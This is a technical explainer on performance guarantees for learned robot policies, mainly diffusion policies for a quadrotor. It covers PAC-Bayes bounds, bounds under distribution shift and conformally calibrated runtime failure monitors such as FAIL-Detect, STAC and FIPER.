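A good prior gives a tighter bound because $P$ can stay closer to it. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, built a prior by behaviour cloning with a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model that turns a short random vector and an observation into an action. After training the network on demonstrations, they froze it and used new simulated environments to adjust only the distribution of the random vector. The KL term therefore depended on 5 or 10 numbers instead of all the network's weights.

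| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured in simulation | Measured on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| Pushing boxes, easier version | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 86.7% |
| Pushing boxes, harder version | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 80.0% |
| Indoor navigation | 1,000 | 74.1% | 79.9% | Not tested |

In the easier pushing task, the real arm fell slightly short of the guarantee. The shortfall could be chance, since there were only 45 real trials, but Ren and colleagues suspect imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics. The guarantee did not formally cover the real arm, because all the training environments were simulated.

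A diffusion policy also turns random numbers into actions, so engineers could in principle freeze its network and adjust only the distribution of its starting noise. The quadrotor's chunk of 16 three-dimensional set-points starts from 48 random numbers. Moving the mean of each by half a standard deviation gives a KL divergence of $48\times0.5^2/2=6$, which is small enough for a useful bound. This assumes that the denoising steps add no further noise and that the drone keeps one noise sample for the whole flight. Ren and colleagues' robot kept one random vector throughout each navigation run, but they did not test a diffusion policy.

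In *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) used a generative model to produce environments rather than actions. Their simulated quadrotor used a depth camera to choose short manoeuvres as it flew through tunnels with cylindrical obstacles. They generated 50 sets of 50 practice tunnels and trained one network on each set. The prior gave the 50 networks equal weight, and they then used $N$ tunnels from the target distribution to set the final weights.

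Each network had about 14,000 parameters, but the last stage only chose among 50 finished networks, so the KL divergence could not exceed $\ln50\approx3.9$. Agarwal and colleagues compared this method with an earlier one that used some of the $N$ tunnels to build its prior. The loss was the fraction of 12 manoeuvres that the drone had not completed when it collided.

| Target tunnels | Bound, generated prior | Measured cost | Bound, earlier method | Measured cost |
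|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 0.209 | 0.138 | 0.298 | 0.197 |
| 1,480 | 0.196 | 0.138 | 0.260 | 0.183 |
| 4,480 | 0.168 | 0.139 | 0.215 | 0.184 |

The practice tunnels did not have to match the target tunnels, which had 23 obstacles each. The generator behind these results placed 30 in each practice tunnel, and the bounds generally improved with more practice obstacles. In the mug task, a generator of hollow cylinders raised the guaranteed success rate to 94.6%, from Ren and colleagues' 93.0% for the same 500 mugs. A real robot arm succeeded in 29 of 30 trials.

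### When deployment differs from training

These guarantees all assume that the new environments come from the training distribution. The simplest way to relax this assumption uses the total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For costs between 0 and 1,

$$C_{\mathcal D'}(P)\le C_{\mathcal D}(P)+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mathcal D,\mathcal D') .$$

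Suppose air moves in 50% of the training halls and 70% of the deployment halls, and the halls are otherwise alike. The distance between the two distributions is then 0.2, which raises an upper bound of 0.22 to 0.42.

Now suppose training had no wind and deployment always has some. The event "the air is moving" has probability 0 in training and 1 in deployment, so the distance is 1. The bound becomes 1.22, which is useless because no cost can exceed 1. A breeze of 1 cm/s gives the same bound as a storm, and more training flights in still air do not help.

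No proof can turn a policy's still-air record into a guarantee for wind without further assumptions, because a policy that always crashes in wind can have the same still-air record as one that never does. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, illustrate the general problem using a learner that has to find a hidden rectangle by testing points inside a fixed square. However many points it tests, it cannot locate any part of the rectangle outside the square.

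### Assuming that cost changes smoothly

One useful assumption is that a small change in wind speed causes only a small change in average cost. Let $c(w)$ be the average cost at wind speed $w$, with everything else distributed as in training, and suppose

$$|c(w)-c(w')|\le L\,|w-w'| .$$

Then

$$C_{\mathcal D'}(P)\le C_{\mathcal D}(P)+L\,W(\mathcal D,\mathcal D') ,$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of wind speed. It is the smallest average change in speed that turns one distribution into the other. If all training took place in still air, $W$ is simply the mean wind speed in deployment. With $L=0.05$ per m/s and a mean wind of 2 m/s, the bound rises from 0.22 to 0.32.

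We cannot measure $L$ from still-air flights, but we can estimate it from physics. In the earlier example, a low-level controller tracking fixed set-points let a disturbance of 1 m/s² push the drone 17 cm off course. With the drag of Huang's racing quadrotor, an 8 m/s wind would push it about 8 cm. If the cost is the offset in metres, capped at 1, $L$ is about 0.01 per m/s. This assumes the policy keeps sending the same set-points. If it reacts badly to an unfamiliar offset, the cost could rise much faster.

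Crashes can also start abruptly. If every gap leaves exactly 30 cm of clearance, the drone may pass safely when the wind pushes it less than 30 cm off course but crash every time it is pushed 30 cm or more. No finite $L$ describes such a jump in the crash rate. When gaps vary in width, the average crash rate rises more gradually.

### Preparing for the worst nearby distribution

Another approach bounds the cost for every deployment distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. Majumdar and colleagues assume that the KL divergence of $\mathcal D'$ from $\mathcal D$ is at most $B$. They first bound the cost under $\mathcal D$, then find the largest cost that a distribution within this limit could produce.

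The test used a simulated wheeled robot and obstacles whose average radius was 11 cm larger in deployment than in training. This difference gave $B=0.082$. With 5,000 training environments, the robust bound on the collision rate was 19.7%, and the measured rate was 8.2%. Training directly on the deployment distribution would have given a bound of 11.0%.

The total variation method would have given a looser bound here. A standard inequality limits the total variation distance to $\sqrt{B/2}\approx0.20$, and adding this to the ordinary bound of 7.0% gives 27%. The KL limit gives a tighter bound because it restricts how much more common a rare failure can become.

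Neither method helps with moving from still air to wind, because the KL divergence is infinite when deployment includes conditions with zero probability in training. A set based on Wasserstein distance can include light winds even when its centre is still air. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (2018) describes a method that minimises the worst-case cost over such a set. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control of Partially Observable Linear Stochastic Systems* (2022) presents a related method for linear systems with incomplete observations.

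The guarantees in both papers hold when the set is large enough to contain the true distribution of disturbances with high probability. Both papers calculate how large the set must be, given a limited sample from that same distribution. So to cover a change from still air to wind, engineers would have to choose the size using separate knowledge of the wind. A larger set also makes the controller more cautious.

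### Why large diffusion networks are hard to bound

PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks often treat every weight as a random number. If the prior and final distributions are Gaussian with the same standard deviation $s$, and training moves the mean of weight $i$ by $\Delta_i$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert P_0)=\sum_i\frac{\Delta_i^2}{2s^2} .$$

Diffusion policies often have more than 100 million weights. If training moves each of 100 million means by only a tenth of $s$, the KL divergence is 500,000. With 1,000 environments, the second term of the bound is then about 16, which makes the bound uninformative because the cost cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 25 million environments. A larger $s$ lowers the KL divergence but adds more noise to the weights, which can ruin the policy.

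*PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied PAC-Bayes theory to diffusion policies by giving most of the network random weights and adding a KL divergence term to the training loss. The main experiments multiplied this term by a factor between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$. On the Robomimic tasks, factors above $10^{-5}$ made performance worse. With factors this small, the training objective is no longer a valid upper bound, and the paper reports no numerical guarantee.

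Even a valid version of the bound would limit only the error in predicting noise on expert data, not the cost of flights in which the policy's own actions determine the states it reaches. The theorem also assumes that training examples are independent, but action chunks from the same demonstration overlap.

The method can still improve training. On Tool-Hang, it raised average success from 40.1% to 73.8%. But on Transport, success fell from 76.1% to 70.1% even though the method reduced the noise-prediction error from 0.062 to 0.022. All 200 runs on a real arm succeeded, but the arm replayed 20 trajectories ten times each without feedback, so these runs provide little evidence about generalisation.

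Useful bounds exist for some neural-network policies. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) derives one for Soft Actor-Critic, a common reinforcement learning method. The bound accounts for dependence between successive states by using how long the starting state continues to affect later ones. The enormous KL term remains a problem for a large diffusion network.

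### Testing a fixed policy in fresh environments

*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) explains that the prior can be informative, as long as it is independent of the validation data used for the bound. Engineers can therefore train a diffusion policy however they like, freeze it, and run it in new environments. Since $P$ and $P_0$ are then the same, the KL divergence is zero however many weights the network has.

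For a fixed policy, ordinary confidence limits are tighter still. If the policy crashes in 100 of 1,000 fresh environments, the exact 99% upper limit on its crash rate is about 12%, compared with 22% in the PAC-Bayes example. But engineers cannot also train the policy on those 1,000 environments. When environments are scarce, a PAC-Bayes bound can be the better choice because engineers can use the same environments to train the policy and to compute the bound.

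Testing several policies and picking the one with the best performance bound lowers the confidence in that bound. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) shows that if each of $m$ policies has a bound with confidence $1-\delta$, confidence in the best bound can fall to $(1-\delta)^m$. With ten policies, 95% confidence can become 60%.

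Fresh tests also help under distribution shift, because the bound needs no distance term if the test environments come from the deployment distribution. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) tested a diffusion policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup with nothing else on the table. In 50 trials with another red object in view, the policy succeeded four times, which gave a 95% lower limit of 3.5% on its success rate. In 50 trials with objects of other colours, it succeeded 38 times, and the lower limit was 64.1%.

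The effect of a change in environment can be hard to predict. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues tested five diffusion policies in simulation after changing the colours of objects or their surroundings. Performance fell sharply on two tasks but not on the other three. They conclude that engineers have to test a policy in the new conditions unless they make assumptions about how those conditions differ from the original ones.

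When real tests are scarce, engineers can combine simulated flights with an allowance for the difference between simulation and reality. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager show that if the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most $\alpha$, adding $\alpha$ to the upper limit on the simulated rate gives a valid limit for the real robot. After 299 simulated flights without a crash, the 95% upper limit on the simulated crash rate is 1%, so an allowance of 5 percentage points gives a limit of 6% for real flights. Because $\alpha$ limits the difference in crash rates, not the difference in environments, it can be small even when every real flight has wind and no simulated flight does. Engineers still need flights in wind, or a reliable model of how wind affects the drone, to show that it is small.

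## Detecting unfamiliar conditions during operation

Engineers can add a runtime monitor to warn when a particular flight is going wrong. The monitor is a program that computes a score from the policy's inputs and outputs and raises a warning when the score crosses a threshold. A diffusion policy gives no such warning itself, because it produces a plausible chunk of actions for any observation. A bound on the average crash rate doesn't provide one either, because it describes many flights together.

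### Four signals and their blind spots

| Signal | What it should catch in the quadrotor example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training observations | New objects, a tilted camera, a drone far from any recorded route | A gust that leaves the view familiar |
| Spread of the sampled actions | A scene where no recorded manoeuvre clearly fits | Confident replay of the wrong manoeuvre |
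| Agreement between successive chunks | A push that moves the drone away from where the last chunk assumed it would be | A smooth flight to the wrong place |
| Progress on the task | A drone held back by a headwind | Anything that causes a crash within seconds |

A constant sensor offset can escape all of these signals. In the earlier example, the drone's distance from its line follows $x_{h+1}=0.8x_h-0.2e$ when every reading has the same error $e$. The monitor receives only the reading $y_h=x_h+e$, and substituting it gives

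$$y_{h+1}=0.8\,y_h .$$

A drone with perfect sensors produces the same sequence when it corrects a real deviation, so the monitor needs an independent reference, such as a landmark.

Wind leaves more evidence. In the earlier example of a steady wind that adds 1 cm per step, the drone is 5.7 cm off course after eight actions. The policy's new chunk will disagree with the rest of the old one if the policy reacts to this offset, but not if it ignores it.

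Comparing the outcome with the command is a more direct check for a dynamics shift. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a monitor that scores how well the current image fits the earlier images and the commanded actions. Such a monitor could react to a view that is familiar but should not have followed from the commands.

### The lookup table's similarity flag

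The lookup table of He and colleagues has a simple distance monitor. It compares the current encoded observation with the stored ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. If even the best match is below a threshold, the robot switches to a fallback instead of replaying the stored actions.

He and colleagues tried this in the seven altered scenes of their cup study. With a threshold of 0.9 and only camera images as input, the table flagged all seven. With a threshold of 0.75, it flagged two and chose the correct grasp in the other five. The stricter setting would therefore have stopped the robot in five scenes it could handle. Adding the arm's pose to the vector reduced the flags at 0.9 from seven to five, probably because the pose was familiar even when the images were not. He and colleagues report that the threshold needed careful tuning.

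### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Conformal calibration replaces this tuning with a rule. Engineers record $M$ successful runs that the monitor did not train on and note the highest score in each. For a chosen false-alarm rate $\delta$, the threshold is the score with rank

$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil ,$$

counting from the lowest and rounding up. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any place among the $M+1$ scores. With 50 runs and $\delta=0.05$, the threshold is the 49th score. A new run exceeds it only by ranking 50th or 51st, which has a probability of $2/51$, or 3.9%.

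This argument assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, but the false-alarm limit it can guarantee depends on the number of runs. With ten runs, even setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees a limit of only $1/11$, or about 9%. Guaranteeing 5% takes at least 19 runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes another failure detector, uses a quantile without the correction for sample size and therefore treats its false-alarm rate as approximate.

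The guarantee does not cover missed failures. A monitor that never raises a warning also satisfies it.

### FAIL-Detect

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, present FAIL-Detect, which combines a score for unfamiliar observations with a conformal threshold. Their best score, logpZO, comes from a separate flow-matching network that learns to turn observations $O$ from successful demonstrations into random noise $Z$. At points on the straight line from $O$ to $Z$, the network $f$ predicts the direction $Z-O$. For a new observation, the monitor takes a single step from the start of the line and measures the result:

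$$\hat Z=O+f(O,0),\qquad \text{score}=\lVert\hat Z\rVert^2 .$$

If the noise is independent of the observations and averages zero, a perfectly trained network returns $-O$ at the start of the line, so the score is zero. A high score means that the network's output does not cancel the observation, which should happen mainly when the observation is unfamiliar.

Scores rise and fall during a normal run, so the threshold varies with time. At each moment, it equals the average score from one group of successful runs plus a margin. The margin is based on the furthest that normal runs in a second group stray from that average.

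Xu, Nguyen and colleagues tested flow-matching and diffusion policies on four simulated Robomimic tasks and two tasks with a real two-armed robot. Partway through some simulated runs, they raised a camera by 10 cm. This lowered the flow-matching policy's success from 85% to 63% on Transport and from 77% to 53% on Tool-Hang. In tests with the real robot, they pulled a towel away between folds, crumpled it beforehand or replaced it with one of a new colour.

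Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the monitor catches and the share of successes that it does not flag. Random guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, but these figures are somewhat optimistic because the best score for each test was chosen afterwards.

On average, the best warnings came before a successful run would have finished. But on the Square task, the score jumped when the nut slipped from the gripper, so the monitor detected a failure that was already happening. A drone monitor that reacted this late might not give a warning until the collision.

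### Consistency and progress monitors

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a monitor that compares successive chunks. If the policy predicts 16 actions and executes 8, the last 8 actions of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. Comparing one sample from each would be misleading, because a diffusion policy may sample a left-hand route once and a right-hand route the next time. The monitor therefore samples a batch of chunks, typically 256, at each observation and measures the distance $D$ between the old and new distributions over the shared moments. It adds these distances up:

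$$\eta_j=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}D(\text{old}_i,\text{new}_{i+1}).$$

The method raises a warning when $\eta_j$ exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. Agia calls it STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency.

In one simulated test, two mobile robots had to close a box. Changing the box's size lowered the diffusion policy's success rate from 91% to 41%. Across familiar and altered boxes, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. It raised warnings after an average of 7.2 seconds with familiar boxes and 14.7 seconds with altered ones, in runs limited to 24 seconds. A monitor based on the variance of the sampled actions caught only 26% of failures. Three monitors based on distance from familiar observations raised false alarms in every successful run with an altered box.

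STAC works less well when a policy fails smoothly, for example by dropping a cloth before it reaches the object to be covered. In tests dominated by such failures, STAC caught 44% of failures. Agia added a progress monitor, a vision-language model that uses a video of the run, a task description and the elapsed time to detect whether the robot is failing. STAC and the monitor together caught 93% of failures, but false alarms rose by 7 percentage points.

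The monitor needs video, because in the box task GPT-4o wrongly flagged every successful run when it received a single image, but only 9% when it received the whole sequence. It took 14 seconds on average to answer, so this monitor suits a drone that has stopped making progress but is too slow for one about to hit a pillar.

Agia also tested both monitors on a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, using 10 failed and 10 successful runs:

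| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Progress monitor | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

A monitor that misses a quarter of failures could still detect ten out of ten. The STAC threshold was also set using only ten successful runs, which is too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

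On Push-T, STAC caught fewer failures when the policy executed shorter chunks: 95% with eight actions per chunk, 78% with four and 61% with two. With shorter chunks, less changes between one observation and the next. Shortening the quadrotor's chunks so that it reacts faster to people would therefore weaken this monitor.

Adding up the distances can also delay the warning. On the Square task, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues found that STAC warned after 352 steps on average, although a successful run took about 151. With their time-varying threshold, the warning came after 119 steps. A failed run usually lasts until the time limit, so its total distance keeps growing. A simple timer might therefore catch some of the same failures.

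### Requiring two warnings at once

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that an unfamiliar observation or an uncertain action alone is weak evidence of failure. Their monitor, FIPER, scores both and warns only when both scores are high.

FIPER uses a network $g$ with fixed random weights and trains another network $f$ to match its output on observations from successful runs. The score for an observation $O$ is $\lVert f(O)-g(O)\rVert$, which tends to be larger when $O$ is unlike the observations used to train $f$. Both networks receive the policy's own encoding of the images, which reduces the effect of details that the policy ignores.

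To score actions, FIPER samples a batch of chunks and divides the space of predicted hand positions into cells. If a share $p_c$ of the samples falls in cell $c$ at a given future step, the entropy for that step is

$$-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c ,$$

and the score adds up the steps. Suppose half of the samples pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, each half within one cell. The entropy is 1 bit however wide the pillar is, whereas the variance grows with its width. Samples scattered evenly over eight cells give 3 bits. The measure therefore treats a clear choice between two routes as less worrying than having no clear route.

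FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent observations. Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested it with diffusion and flow-matching policies on three simulated and two real tasks, with 50 successful runs for calibration in each simulated task and 10 in each real one. These are the averages over the five tasks:

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Warning, as a share of the maximum run length |
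|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to clusters of familiar observations | 99% | 76% | 9% |
| logpZO, from FAIL-Detect | 55% | 16% | 35% |
| STAC | 52% | 17% | 42% |
| FIPER's observation score alone | 89% | 55% | 18% |
| FIPER's action score alone | 92% | 44% | 25% |
| FIPER | 92% | 35% | 30% |

The researchers chose each monitor's window and threshold type based on how well it performed on these same tasks. For FIPER, they chose a threshold calculated separately for each moment, which the conformal guarantee does not cover. A 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent moments would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm during the run. With a conformal band, FIPER caught 72% of failures with 16% false alarms, and the average warning came at 47% of the maximum run length.

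STAC did much worse here than in Agia's tests, even on recordings from the same Push-T experiment, where it caught 49% of failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues used a sliding window instead of a running total, which probably explains part of the difference. They also note that STAC reacts when a policy commits to one of several routes. If half of a drone's sampled chunks pass left of a pillar and all of them pass left at the next observation, the two distributions differ even though nothing is wrong.

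In one test, a robot had to fold a rope into a pretzel, and rotating the rope about its own axis changed how it bent. The first images could not show this change in dynamics, which became visible only when the robot put one end down and it sprang back. FIPER caught all ten failures in this task, with 30% false alarms, but the rotation caused only two of those failures. A monitor might similarly detect wind once the wind has moved the drone somewhere unusual.

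Requiring both warnings creates a blind spot when a policy confidently replays a recorded action in an unfamiliar scene. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, instead compare several networks trained on the same data. They start the networks from the same noise and measure how much their velocity fields $v_1$ and $v_2$ differ along the path that one of them follows:

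$$\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_1-v_2\rVert^2\,ds .$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished action. For exact velocity fields, the integral equals the KL divergence between the two action distributions. If the demonstrations contain both routes round a pillar, well-trained networks should all learn both, so the choice of route does not itself make them disagree. The score's overall accuracy in detecting failures was 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods. But networks trained only in still air could agree on the same wrong action in wind.

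### When normal conditions change

A conformal threshold assumes that new successful runs resemble those used for calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that new surroundings, worn hardware and sensor drift break this assumption.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues saw the effect on their real robot. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most of their monitors did worse once the starting conditions changed, and some flagged nearly every successful run. The robot could still finish the task, but it often moved slowly or jerkily, which raised the monitors' scores. In simulation, the thresholds still worked after the camera moved.

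The false-alarm rate is at most $\delta+d$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of successful runs before and after the change. This bound, like the one on crash rates, is useless for a move from still air to wind.

Engineers can recalibrate the detector using successful flights in wind, much as Xu, Nguyen and colleagues set separate thresholds for each altered setting. But some of their band widths came from only 12 to 18 runs, too few for a 5% guarantee. Recalibration also requires knowing which setting the robot is in, and with a threshold raised to tolerate strong wind, the detector may miss failures in calm air.

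### What a drone can do after a warning

Stopping is a less dependable fallback for a drone than for a robot arm, because a drone can hover in wind only if its controller can correct for the wind and its motors are strong enough to counter it. A drone with a faulty position estimate will hover in the wrong place, and landing requires clear ground below.

The warning also has to come early enough to prevent the failure. The published detection times are measured from the start of a task, so they do not show how long the robot had left to act. A short gust can pass between two of the quadrotor's observations, so a monitor that updates once per chunk may react too late. A low-level controller that measures acceleration much more often is better suited to detecting gusts.

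False alarms matter more when the fallback is risky. If 5% of flights would crash without a monitor, and FIPER's average rates applied to the drone, the monitor would catch 92% of those flights but also interrupt 35% of the safe ones. It would intervene in about 38% of all flights, and only about one warning in eight would be genuine. Even if every warning came in time, the monitor would reduce crashes only if the fallback crashed less than about 12% of the time it was used. Engineers would have to measure the fallback's crash rate in the same wind that triggers the warnings.
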